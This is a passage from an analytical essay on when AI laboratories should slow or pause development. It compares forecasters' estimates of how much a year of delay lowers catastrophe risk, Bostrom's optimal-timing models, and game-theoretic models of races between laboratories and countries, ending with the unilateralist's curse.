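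Thomas Larsen, an author of the project's international proposal, Plan A, told Axios that development under the plan would take perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarise the plan, report that Kokotajlo still sees a roughly 15 percent chance of total catastrophe under it, and that the plan's authors see a 5 to 20 percent chance that it or something like it will happen. A fall from 75 to 15 percent over nine extra years would be 6.7 percentage points a year. I don't put much weight on this figure, because the two percentages come from different scenarios and the plan includes mutual verification between countries as well as extra time.

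| Source | Estimate | Points per year |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland, 2022 | Risk of 60, 55 and 50% as AGI arrives later | 0.67, then 0.33 |
| Kokotajlo, 2022, same periods | 90, 75 and 50% | 2.0, then 1.7 |
| Greenblatt, 2022, same periods | 53, 41 and 30% | 1.6, then 0.7 |
| Grace, 2022, same periods | 12, 11 and 8% | 0.13, then 0.2 |
| McAleese, 2022 | Straight-line fall from 50% | 1.0 |
| Commenter on serial time | 0.5 to 1% of the future for each doubling of the late period | 0.16 to 0.32 for a fifth year |
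| Barnett, 2025 | No meaningful effect on a 4% risk | Close to 0 |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | A well-timed two-year pause removes a third to a half of takeover risk | 7 to 10 if the risk is 40% |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | 75% at full speed, about 40% with safety cases | No conversion without a length of delay |

The commenter's figure is a share of the future's value, not a probability, and it converts to percentage points of probability only if a success is worth the whole future and a failure is worth nothing. The value of an extra year also depends on how long the late period already is. Going from one year to two doubles the period and is worth 0.5 to 1 point, while going from ten years to eleven is worth 0.07 to 0.14 points.

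These figures are all estimates, but they suggest that a laboratory should ask which months its action takes. If the programme takes six months from ordinary years, each worth about 1 point, it loses half a point and gains one. Suppose instead, for illustration, that one of the six months comes from the period Greenblatt wants to extend, when a year is worth 8 points. The loss is then 5/12 × 1 + 1/12 × 8, or 1.08 points, mostly from that one month, and the programme does slight harm.

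### What people would risk to avoid the wait

Barnett's main reply to Grace was that some of the disagreement is about values. He asked how bad it would be if slower AI delayed treatments that could have saved our ageing parents and billions of others, a question two people could answer differently even if they agreed on every forecast.

Logan Riggs, another commenter, argued that delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of doom by at least 1 percentage point a year. About 1 percent of the world's population dies each year, so if AI would end those deaths, a year's delay would mean losing 1 percent of the people alive. His threshold weights everyone now alive equally. A parent who cares mostly about young children, who are far less likely to die in any given year, should accept a year's delay for a reduction of 0.1 points or even 0.02. Michael Dickens pointed out that the threshold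 also leaves out everyone not yet born, and Riggs agreed that counting them would lower it drastically.

The most quoted numbers from this discussion, Greenblatt's 0.1 percent and Oliver Habryka's 0.01 percent, differ tenfold, but Greenblatt was giving his own view and Habryka was guessing at society's. Greenblatt's figure, with everything considered, was 0.1 percent of existential risk per year of delay. Habryka, who runs the forum, called that "very aggressive" as a view for society. He would be extremely surprised if any government knowingly accepted a 0.1 percent risk of extinction to get AGI a year sooner, and guessed that society would accept closer to 0.01 percent.

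But most of Greenblatt's 0.1 reflected a danger that Habryka's figure left out. Greenblatt was imagining that the United States was already acting strongly against misalignment and that AI had been delayed for years as a result. In that scenario, each further year carries perhaps a 1 percent chance of a shock, such as a war, after which less careful people might build the AI. He said his figure would be 0.002 percent if human deaths were the only harm from delay. Habryka accepted the explanation. On the question Habryka had in mind, Greenblatt was more cautious by a factor of five, although he was giving his own values and Habryka was guessing at society's.

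| Who | Price of waiting (points per year) | Whose values, and on what conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Riggs | 1 | Everyone now alive counts equally |
| Riggs | 0.02 to 0.1 | Someone who cares mostly about their young children |
| Barnett | Nearer 1 than 0.1 | Common sense, judged from how people behave |
| Greenblatt | 0.1 | His own, including the danger that careful government breaks down |
| Greenblatt | 0.002 | His own, if deaths are the only cost of delay |
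| Habryka | About 0.01 | A guess at what society would endorse |

Barnett based his figure on how people behave. They spend far more on health care than on preventing extinction, governments run up debts, and birth rates are falling, so he concluded that most people care mainly about those already alive. Greenblatt answered that by the same test people care little about dying of old age, since they spend even less on curing it. He started from the death rate of Americans in their thirties, about 0.25 percent a year, and halved it to allow for concern about children, which again gave roughly 0.1 percent. Barnett replied that much ordinary medicine, including anti-smoking campaigns, is in effect work on ageing, and Greenblatt partly accepted this.

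I doubt that behaviour can settle the question, because people rarely face the choice in this form. Greenblatt noted that people might feel differently about adding 0.1 points of risk by speeding AI up than about declining to remove 0.1 points by slowing it down. Governments live with large nuclear risks that they could reduce by giving something up, but that doesn't show they would agree to create those risks. A laboratory deciding whether to take time from everyone else is deciding whether to speed AI up, so the stricter attitude toward adding risk seems right for it.

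Waiting may also do less harm than the number of deaths suggests. A pause on superhuman AI need not stop weaker systems from doing medical research. If they continued, the delay would lose only the lives that they could not save. One commenter suggested cryonic preservation for people who would die during a delay. Barnett answered that he couldn't persuade everyone on Earth to sign up, and that curing ageing would be much better than reviving people who had already suffered it.

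### Bostrom's answer for people alive today

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) contains the most complete calculation of what is lost by waiting. Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which here means that only the interests of existing people count. He compares humanity to a patient with heart disease who is considering a risky operation. The patient may die during the operation but will certainly die without it, and the sensible question is when to operate.

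In Bostrom's simplest model, the choice is to launch a superintelligence now or never. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, they keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old indefinitely, which gives them about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, their expected remaining lifespan is (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which exceeds 40 years if x is below 97 percent. If success added only 20 years, the break-even risk would be 33 percent, or 67 percent if life also became twice as good. When a reader took the 97 percent as an acceptable level of risk, Bostrom objected that this would be highly misleading. The model leaves out the option of waiting until the risk is lower.

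His second model puts that option in. Let q be the risk of catastrophe if the launch happens now, m₀ the yearly death rate today, and m₁ the death rate after a success. During a year of waiting, a fraction m₀ of people die, and each of them loses a 1 − q chance of a very long life. In return, everyone gets another ordinary year before taking the gamble, which is worth m₁ of a long life. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as

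yearly fall in q > m₀(1 − q) − m₁

The right-hand side is the loss from waiting. With m₀ at 1/40 and m₁ at 1/1,400, it is 1.9 points a year when q is 20 percent and 1.2 when q is 50 percent. That is higher than every figure in the discussion under Grace's essay, and about a thousand times Greenblatt's 0.002.

The waiting times below come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Each rate of progress is the share of the remaining risk that a year of safety work removes.

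| Safety progress per year | Risk today 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

If the risk is 20 percent and progress cuts it by 10 percent a year, the first year of waiting removes about 2 percentage points. That is only just more than is needed to justify the deaths during that year, so the wait is short. In general, the longest waits come with fairly slow progress. If progress is very fast, the risk soon falls far enough to launch, and if it is very slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths.

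One reader worried that following the model would never lead to a launch, because anyone who ran it again a year later would get the same advice to wait. This happens only if the risk stops falling. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the recommended wait is 9.4 years. A year later, the risk is 45 percent and the remaining wait is 8.4 years.

Bostrom then varies the values. The next table shows what happens at 10 percent progress a year.

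| Assumption | Wait if the risk is 20% | Wait if the risk is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | 8.1 months | 9.4 years |
| Future years discounted by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Discounting, and life after success twice as good | None | 6.7 years |
| The same, but extra years of life matter less and less | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting favors waiting because most of the 1,400 years lie far in the future, while a catastrophe would take years people are about to live. With no safety progress and a 50 percent risk, discounting changes the recommendation from launching at once to never launching. Making life after success better favors launching sooner, but only up to a point, because even a wonderful future gives no reason to launch today if a short wait makes reaching it much more likely. Bostrom also finds that giving extra weight to people who are worse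 off shortens the wait.

The death rate is the assumption I find most doubtful. The model turns an average of 40 years left to live into a constant 2.5 percent chance of dying each year. But Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75 percent of the world's population, and the current rate is what matters for a decision about the next few years. Using 0.75 percent instead lowers the yearly fall in risk needed to justify waiting from 1.9 points to about 0.5 when the risk is 20 percent. If progress cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, the wait then grows from eight months to about eleven years, or somewhat less if we allow for the ageing of people now alive.

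Another reader objected that superintelligence is not the only hope for people alive today, because ordinary biotechnology might keep many of those now aged 30 or 40 alive until better treatments exist. Bostrom does consider cases in which life expectancy rises without advanced AI, and people lose less by waiting as it rises.

The ethical disagreement matters when v, the risk removed by a year of delay, is enough to justify waiting for some people but not others. If an ordinary year removes 0.67 points of risk, as Lifland's forecasts imply, someone who requires a 1-point reduction to accept a year's delay should want AI sooner, and someone who requires 0.01 points should want it later. If a year at the critical time removes 7 points, both should want the pause, and so should someone who uses Bostrom's figure of 1.9 points. This is one way to explain his advice to move quickly to AGI and pause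 before full deployment. Even someone who cares only about people now alive can support a long delay if they think it would work.

### If future people count

Bostrom had planned to repeat the analysis from what he calls the impersonal perspective, which includes everyone who might ever live, but he left it out to limit the paper's length. He had already made the main argument in 2003: galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few years wastes a tiny share of the time available, while an existential catastrophe loses all of it. He estimated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. At that rate, a one-year delay would be justified if it lowered the risk by about a ten-millionth of a percentage point, which is effectively zero.

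In practice, delay does more harm, because other things can destroy humanity while it waits. Using Ord's estimates, McAleese put the combined existential risk from nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage and natural disasters at about 0.003 percentage points a year. That is some 300 times less than the 1-point reduction he expected from a year of alignment research. Engineered diseases and other new technologies carry a combined risk of about 8 percent over the century, or roughly 0.08 points a year if spread evenly. Even if McAleese's 1 point were ten times too high, another year would still do slightly more good than harm. He would not extend this to delays of many centuries, because alignment research should eventually bring smaller gains while the other technologies remain dangerous.

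Binder's example in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* uses a background risk of 0.1 percent a year, and Greenblatt also arrived at 0.1 percent. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Binder chose his number to illustrate a formula and Greenblatt was estimating the loss of careful government, not extinction. Still, somebody who counts future people and wants a single figure for c could reasonably start at 0.1. That would cancel most of Grace's 0.13, but only a small part of most other estimates in the first table.

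Barnett rejects this way of counting. He argues that future people have much less clear moral claims than people already alive, because whether they will exist depends on what we decide. He also thinks that sophisticated AIs with long-term plans would probably matter morally, so a future in which they replaced humans would still have some value, and a takeover would be a smaller loss than the usual calculation assumes. Greenblatt replied that even if this is true, some of these futures could be many orders of magnitude better than others, so it would still matter a great deal which one we got.

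The same dispute continued in the comments on *Optimal timing for superintelligence*. One commenter defended the person-affecting view by pointing to falling birth rates and to climate policy, where people have regularly chosen cheap fuel over concern for later generations. An opponent thought this view was about as useful for such a decision as a sociopath's. Even if the first argument accurately describes what people do, it doesn't establish what a laboratory should do with everybody's time.

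Economists have taken positions between these two, and Bostrom summarises some of their results. Charles Jones asked in 2024 how long a society should run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. He found that the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra wealth stops making people happier, and that the society should tolerate much more risk if the AI also lowers ordinary death rates. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that faster growth might improve long-run survival, because richer societies spend more on safety and so get through the dangerous period sooner.

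### Whether success is worth the same at every date

*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, estimates how good the future would be if AI does not take over, depending on whether AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. The estimated value is 30 to 50 percent higher for 2035 than for 2027, and 55 to 90 percent higher for 2035 than for 2045. These estimates challenge the assumption, used so far in this report, that a success in 2027 counts the same as one in 2045.

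The early date does badly mainly because a small group is more likely to gain extreme power when AI advances quickly and institutions have had little time to prepare. The late date does badly mainly because China and other authoritarian states are likely to have more influence by then. A longer wait also adds years of exposure to engineered diseases and war between great powers. Forethought calls the work a rough research note and is less confident than usual in its methods.

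If V is the value of a success, the expected value of the future is S × V. One more year changes it by as much as a change in the success probability of

v + S × (yearly percentage change in V)

Suppose, for illustration, that S is 50 percent. Between 2027 and 2035, V rises by about 4 to 6 percent of its starting value each year, which adds 2 to 3 points to the value of a year. Between 2035 and 2045, it falls by 3.5 to 4.7 percent a year, which subtracts about 1.8 to 2.4 points. These corrections are larger than most estimates for an ordinary year in the first table. On Lifland's figures, a year's delay after 2035 would lower the risk of catastrophe but still make the future worse in expectation.

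That conclusion would need better evidence than we have. The comparison, like Lifland's forecasts, involves worlds that differ in more than the date. Part of the advantage of 2035 over 2027 comes from slower progress near the end, which a deliberate delay might not bring. The fall after 2035 also depends mainly on Forethought's view of Chinese influence, which some readers may not share.

Forethought expects the risk of takeover itself to be lower at later dates, since there will be more safety researchers and more time for institutions to react. But it mentions that some of the extra years could raise the risk if a long delay gave developers time to switch to systems that don't learn first from human writing. Today's models do, which may make it relatively easy to train them to act on human values. A system that learned from scratch to win strategy games would probably be harder to align.

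## How rivals' responses change the result

The comparison has mostly assumed that other developers carry on unchanged whatever the laboratory does. In practice they watch one another, and one laboratory's choice may make the rest hurry or slow down. Take the research programme that gains the world 1 point and takes six months from everyone. If a year is worth 1 point, the programme does half a point of good on balance. But if it alarms the rivals so much that they cut their testing, and dangerous AI arrives another seven months early, the total loss is 1.08 points and the programme does slight harm. (The seven months are illustrative.)

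Let x be the speed at which the laboratory develops AI, and yⱼ the speed of rival j. A small increase in x changes the success probability S by

dS/dx = ∂S/∂x + Σⱼ (∂S/∂yⱼ) × (dyⱼ/dx)

The first term is the effect if the rivals don't react. The sum adds each rival's change of speed, dyⱼ/dx, multiplied by how much that rival's speed matters. Leaving out the sum gives the wrong size for the total effect, and also the wrong sign if the rivals' reactions outweigh the laboratory's own action. To estimate dyⱼ/dx, we need a model of what the rivals want.

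### A race decided by cutting safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) has the simplest such model. It is the race described earlier, which the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. In Bova and colleagues' restatement of the payoffs, a team that wins with safety s avoids disaster with probability s. Its expected payoff is also s, because a disaster destroys the whole prize. A team that loses to it gets (1 − e)s, where e is the losing team's enmity towards the winner.

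Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake by choosing a level just below s − Δ. Winning this way is worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, and losing is worth (1 − e)s, so it overtakes if e × s is greater than Δ. The safest level at which the leader can still win is therefore

s = Δ/e

or 1, if Δ is greater than e.

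For example, suppose the leader's capability is 0.9, the runner-up's is 0.7 and enmity is 0.5. With a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent risk of disaster. A new training trick then adds 0.1 to the capability of any team that has it. If only the runner-up has it, the lead halves, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80 percent. If only the leader has it, the risk falls to 40 percent. If both have it, the lead and the risk stay the same. The whole effect comes from how the teams respond, because the trick doesn't make any particular system more dangerous.

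The same steps apply to a better safety technique. If it halves the speed that both teams lose for a given level of safety, the leader can raise its safety level from 0.4 to 0.8, and the risk falls from 60 to 20 percent.

More teams make the race more dangerous because they narrow the gap at the top. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of n teams leads the second-best by 1/(n + 1) on average, which is a third with two teams and a sixth with five. The formula that Bova and colleagues give for the average risk of disaster produces these figures:

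| Enmity | 2 teams | 3 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 23% | 32% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 42% | 53% | 67% |
| 1 | 67% | 75% | 83% |

Information about the teams' capabilities adds risk too, which *Racing to the precipice* describes as surprising. A runner-up that knows how far behind it is also knows exactly how much safety it must give up to win. If three teams with an enmity of 0.5 know nobody's capability, not even their own, each chooses a safety level of about 0.67 and the risk is 33 percent. If they know every team's capability, the average risk is 53 percent.

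Bova and colleagues use the model to study a windfall clause, a promise by every firm to donate part of any enormous profit from AI. If the firms pledge half the prize to causes they value as much as winning, the pledge effectively halves enmity. With three teams, that lowers the risk from 53 to 32 percent.

### Three laboratories and one commercial prize

In Armstrong's model, teams choose once and give up only safety by going faster. Gan puts three competing laboratories into his hazard model, in which slower development leaves more time for safety knowledge to build up. Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to use for capability research. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the future value of all three. If they survive, each is worth B, and one of them also wins a commercial prize worth 3B. A year's head start multiplies a laboratory's odds of winning against each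 rival by 2.5.

Suppose the three are level, and one considers taking an extra month while the others carry on. It loses in two ways:

- Money that comes a month later is worth 0.25 percent less, at a discount rate of 3 percent a year.
- Its chance of the prize falls by about 1.7 points, from 33.3 to 31.6 percent. That is worth 0.05B. The laboratory's expected value is 2B (its own B plus a third of 3B), so it loses 2.5 percent.

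The month's delay must therefore reduce the industry's cumulative hazard by at least 2.75 percent. Let V be the reduction if all three laboratories delayed. Each laboratory creates a third of the hazard, so one that waits alone removes only V/3. It accepts the delay if V/3 is at least 2.75 percent, so V must be at least 8.3 percent a month.

Under a common rule all three wait together. The hazard falls by the full V, nobody's odds of winning change, and each laboratory loses only the 0.25 percent from discounting. The delay is worthwhile if V is at least 0.25 percent a month, a threshold 33 times lower. For N laboratories with discount rate r, the two conditions are

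alone: V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π
common rule: V ≥ r

where κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds (0.075 here) and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value (0.5).

Many plausible delays fall between the two thresholds. Greenblatt's well-timed two-year pause, if it cut a 40 percent risk by a third to a half, would lower cumulative hazard by 0.20 to 0.29, or roughly 1 percent a month. The three laboratories would want such a pause as a group, and each would refuse it alone. (The risk figures come from different scenarios, so this is only a rough comparison.)

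When the three laboratories race, they spend 50 percent of their computing power on capability research. This leads to Gan's full-speed scenario, in which the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. The shared rule that maximises their joint value cuts capability research to 0.06 percent, which lengthens the period to 69 months and lowers the risk to 6 percent. If the rule is allowed to delay AI by at most twelve months, the risk is 47 percent.

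Gan assumed that racing laboratories spend 50 percent on research, then set the strength of the contest so that they would choose to, so the 8.3 percent does not measure how real companies behave. The useful result is that discounting and the shared hazard account for only 0.75 of the 8.3 percentage points. If laboratories really race this hard despite such danger, something else must be pushing them, and the prize is the only other incentive in the model.

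A new competitor raises the threshold further, because each laboratory then has one more rival to take the prize from. Going from two laboratories to four raises the threshold from 5 to 10.6 percent a month and the risk from 53 to 81 percent. With four, the laboratories put everything but their safety share into research. These figures assume that the industry's total hazard at a given research share doesn't depend on the number of laboratories. If each laboratory instead adds its own hazard, laboratories may race less hard as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

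Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find the same tendency in a model where firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, they put more of it into speed, and disaster becomes more likely when AGI arrives. Above a critical market size, firms race even though the expected value of reaching AGI is negative. But the entry of a cautious public developer can improve the outcome in some circumstances, so a new competitor does not necessarily do harm if it behaves differently from the rest. A safety-focused laboratory that enters the race would have to show that it does behave differently.

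### What one laboratory's restraint achieves

If one of Gan's three laboratories cuts its research to the 0.06 percent that the common rule would set, its rivals cut theirs too, but only from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. That reduction is 27 percent of what the rule would achieve if it bound everyone, and milder restraint gives a similar fraction. The third column below shows what Gan's equations give if the rivals do not react.

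| Restrained laboratory's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if rivals stayed at 50% | Risk after rivals respond | Risk if the rule bound all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 61% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 67% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 69% | 68% | 52% |

A laboratory that ignored its rivals' response would therefore expect its near-stop to lower the risk by 14 points, when the true figure is 18. It would correctly expect a benefit but underestimate it by about a fifth.

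Rivals could also respond by speeding up. When one laboratory drops back, the other two are in a closer contest, each with nearly a 50 percent chance of the prize instead of 33, which makes speed more valuable to them. But their expected payoff is also higher, so they have more to lose in a catastrophe, and a given improvement in their odds adds proportionally less to what they have. This second effect is stronger when the prize is large, so they slow down if it is large and speed up if it is small. The dividing line is a prize of 3B, exactly the value Gan assumes, when one of three laboratories cuts its research slightly, and B when it drops out almost entirely.

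A voluntary agreement among the three laboratories would not last either. With research at 0.06 percent, an extra month of delay saves far less than 8.3 percent, so each laboratory would gain by breaking its promise.

Much of this depends on the assumed 75 percent risk at full speed. Gan repeats the calculation with 25 percent, the forecasting group Samotsvety's estimate of the risk of an AI takeover by 2100. A laboratory then accepts a month's delay if it cuts hazard by at least 1.7 percent. That threshold is about seven times the one under a common rule, compared with 33 times in the 75 percent case. The common rule lowers the risk from 25 to 3.8 percent, a reduction of 21 points instead of 69. The prize accounts for 44 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule instead of 65 percent, averaged over the two orders in which one can remove the causes. Gan reports the effect of one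 laboratory's restraint only for the 75 percent case. In the 25 percent case, his equations would put the risk at about 18.5 percent if one laboratory nearly stopped and its rivals did not react, a reduction a little under a third as large as the common rule's.

The calibration fails if the risk is below about 12 percent, because discounting and the shared hazard alone would then push laboratories beyond 50 percent research, without any effect from the prize. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 percent, which are below that limit. The calibration also fails if AI takes less than about 13 months to cross the dangerous stretch at full speed, but a stretch of 36 months gives much the same results as one of 18.

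Gan's working paper uses scenario judgements as inputs and leaves out some choices that real companies have. In its model, every laboratory spends a fixed 5 percent of its computing power on safety and keeps the same research share throughout. The model excludes revenue from customers, so a laboratory loses nothing by serving them less. A company that could adjust its plans when it saw a rival slow down might respond quite differently.

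### When danger makes both sides slow down

Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that each choose their speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and see what the other does. Safety research raises a capability threshold at a steady speed g, which is less than 1. A disaster can end both firms' profits at any time while the more advanced firm is above the threshold, but not while it is at or below it. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at the smaller rate β with its rival's.

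If the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ and both firms start at the threshold, racing gives each firm 1 − g more capability per unit of time than pacing, which here means advancing exactly as fast as safety does. If both race, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). When λ is below that difference, racing pays better even if both firms do it, so no promise to pace can last.

Now consider a firm that has a small lead over a rival who will race whatever happens. The rival's progress hurts it either way, so by holding back it gives up the full (1 − g)α in growth. In return it avoids the hazard until the rival catches up. It holds back only if λ is higher than (1 − g)α. This gives three regions:

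- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race.
- If λ lies between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both stable.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and racing is not.

Fudenberg and Koh give an example with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, so the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. The hazard rises with capability but is equivalent to a constant 0.9, which puts the firms in the middle region. One firm has a small lead. If its rival will keep racing, slowing down is worth 0.3396 to the leader and racing is worth 0.3448, so it races. If the rival will pace once it has caught up, the leader does better to slow down and let it catch up. Only the leader's expectation of its rival differs between the two cases, so a laboratory in this position can't work out the effect of its restraint from technical facts alone.

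Pacing also depends on each firm seeing what the other has built. Companies use their newest models internally before they release them, and a firm that secretly races during that time gains a lead of 1 − g per unit of time. The firm keeps this lead even after the rival finds out and starts racing too. In the middle region, pacing survives only if the delay between building a model and revealing it is short enough. With the values above, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard of 0.9, the longest tolerable delay is 0.61 units of time. With a hazard of 0.6, it is only 0.09. The delay makes no difference outside the middle region, since pacing always fails below the lower boundary and always survives above the upper one.

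Openness about capabilities makes restraint easier in Fudenberg and Koh's model but disaster more likely in Armstrong's. This is because Armstrong's teams choose once and can use what they know only to cut safety, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can also use it to catch a rival that breaks its word. Openness is therefore more likely to help if laboratories can still react after seeing what others are doing, which is a reason to want outside evaluators working inside them early.

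### Responses to better safety research

Sharing a safety technique may change how fast a laboratory's rivals go. In Gan's model, making safety research 25 percent more productive would lower the risk from 75 to 63 percent if the laboratories kept their speed. But they raise capabilities research from 50 to 61 percent of their computing power, so the risk falls only to 66 percent. When safety research is more productive still, the faster pace cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the reduction in risk. Requiring every laboratory to devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety instead of 5 has a similar effect. Capabilities research rises to 75 percent, all the computing power that remains, and the risk falls to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent for the same share for safety under a common rule.

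The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model respond in the opposite way. With α = 2, β = 1 and a constant hazard of 0.4, they race if safety moves at half of full speed. If it moves at nine tenths of full speed, the boundaries fall to 0.1 and 0.2, both below the hazard, so only pacing is stable.

Better safety research could plausibly make rivals either less cautious or more so. In Gan's model, it reduces the danger ahead, so a month of delay removes less danger and developers are more willing to skip it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress lets firms move quickly without danger, so they give up little by staying safe. If a technique only makes catastrophe less likely, its effect is closer to Gan's model, and rivals will probably use some of the extra safety to go faster. Fudenberg and Koh's model is a closer match if the technique lets developers determine how far they can safely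 go and continues to do so as models improve.

The models disagree more sharply about publishing capability research. Gan finds that if every laboratory immediately published every finding, they would all slow down to the pace of the common rule, because none could get ahead and any advance would raise the danger from all of them. In Armstrong's model, sharing that makes the teams equally capable is the worst case, because with no lead the winner's safety falls to zero. Equal teams in that model can still win by skipping safety work, whereas full, immediate publication in Gan's model leaves them no private way to win. Real publication is late and incomplete, as Gan acknowledges, so it can shrink the leader's margin without ending the contest. A laboratory therefore can't count on slowing its rivals by publishing a training method.

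### Does a rival's possible victory justify racing?

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* puts the usual case for racing in one sentence: if we don't build it, then they will. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, identify four assumptions behind it:

- Developers can build AGI soon.
- Whoever controls AGI first gains a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate everyone else.
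- A country's security and prosperity depend on who gains that advantage.
- Rivals are racing already or are likely to start.

On this view, two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing is therefore the better choice for each country, whatever the other does.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the outcome in which both race should be scored 1, not 2. Solving alignment would not prevent the misuse of AGI, a preventive war or a gradual transfer of power from people to machines, and racing leaves less time for laws and institutions to adapt. AI might also make nuclear deterrence less stable, for example by revealing where an enemy's submarines are. Racing also weakens alignment work. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before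 the next one replaces it. And an evaluation that finds a system dangerous achieves little if competition keeps the developer from stopping.

These are good reasons to think a race would go badly, but changing the 2 to a 1 does not by itself change the decision, because a country whose rival races still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only the order of the numbers matters, and the order is the same. They are also unsure whether a country should race if its rival certainly will. Their conclusion also depends on the premise that one side's choice affects the other's.

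If we treat the numbers as real payoffs, we can work out how much your choice must influence the rival for holding back to be better. Suppose the rival races with probability p if you race and q if you don't. Racing is worth 4 − 3p and holding back is worth 3 − 3q, so holding back is better if p − q is more than one third. For example, if p is 0.9 and q is 0.4, holding back is worth 1.8 and racing is worth 1.3. With the original payoff of 2 for a mutual race, racing would be better, at 2.2 to 1.8. The dangers of a race therefore matter to the decision, but only if restraint has a good chance of preventing one.

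The result also depends on how large a lead domination requires. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that a country may need to be many steps ahead, and doubt that anyone could keep such a lead. AI companies probably cannot yet stop a determined state from stealing their models, and a country that feared domination might sabotage its rival's data centres. If a narrow victory does not bring domination, racing alone is worth less than 4 and coming second is worth more than 0. If the value of racing alone falls below 3 and the value of coming second rises above 1, holding back is better whatever the rival does.

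Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives the bleakest answer, which is that a rational developer may deploy AGI even though it expects to lose by doing so. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI is worth 60 to whoever deploys it first, the launch cost is 10, the chance that it is aligned is 50 percent, and each side loses 100 if it is not. Deploying is worth 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 100 − 10 = −30. Waiting while the rival deploys an equally risky system is worth −50, because a catastrophe would hit both sides. If the loss is 1,000 instead of 100, the values are −480 and −500. Deploying is still better by 20 because the expected loss from catastrophe is the same either way. Tan calls the range of prizes for which deploying has a negative expected value but is still better than waiting the "suicide region". In this example, it runs from 20 to 120 when the loss is 100,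 and from 20 to 1,020 when the loss is 1,000.

The cancellation holds only if the rival is certain to deploy. Suppose instead that if you wait, the rival deploys with probability q, and otherwise nobody deploys and both get nothing. Deploying first is then better only if q is above 60 percent when the loss is 100, or above 96 percent when it is 1,000. A larger catastrophe is therefore a much stronger deterrent, as it is for Fudenberg and Koh's firms. Tan intends his model for a race that is already under way. He contrasts it with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which players choose before the race begins and a large enough danger can make cooperation stable. Sharing the prize would also help. In the example with a loss of 100, the suicide region disappears if the loser gets at least 45 percent of what AGI is worth.

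The case for racing is strongest for a developer that is actually safer than its rival, as in the win-share formula. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium". If the loss from a catastrophe is 100 and the rival's system has only a 40 percent chance of being aligned, waiting is worth −60 instead of −50. The developer would then be indifferent between deploying and waiting even if AGI were worth nothing to it. The premium grows with the size of the catastrophe, so those most afraid of misaligned AI have the most reason to hurry, provided they are right about their rivals. If two laboratories each believe the other is 10 percentage points less safe, at least one is wrong, but both will hurry.

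## Deciding when the estimates are uncertain or biased

If two laboratories each think the other is careless, they have made a factual error that better information might correct. But a problem can arise even when everyone's estimates are as accurate as can be expected. If several laboratories can take the same step, only one has to think it worthwhile for it to happen, and that is usually the laboratory with the most overoptimistic estimate.

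### The unilateralist's curse

People who win auctions often pay too much, because the winner is whoever valued the item most. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with this "winner's curse". *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a similar problem among people who all want to do good, and calls it the *unilateralist's curse*.

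Suppose five laboratories have found the same training trick, and each is deciding whether to publish it. If any one of them publishes, everybody has the trick. The true value of publishing is V. Each laboratory's estimate is V plus a random error, which follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and each publishes if its own estimate is positive. If V is −1, a laboratory publishes by mistake only if its error is greater than 1. Writing F for the cumulative normal distribution, the probability of this is

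p = 1 − F(1) = 0.16

The probability that at least one of the five publishes is

P = 1 − (1 − p)⁵ = 0.58

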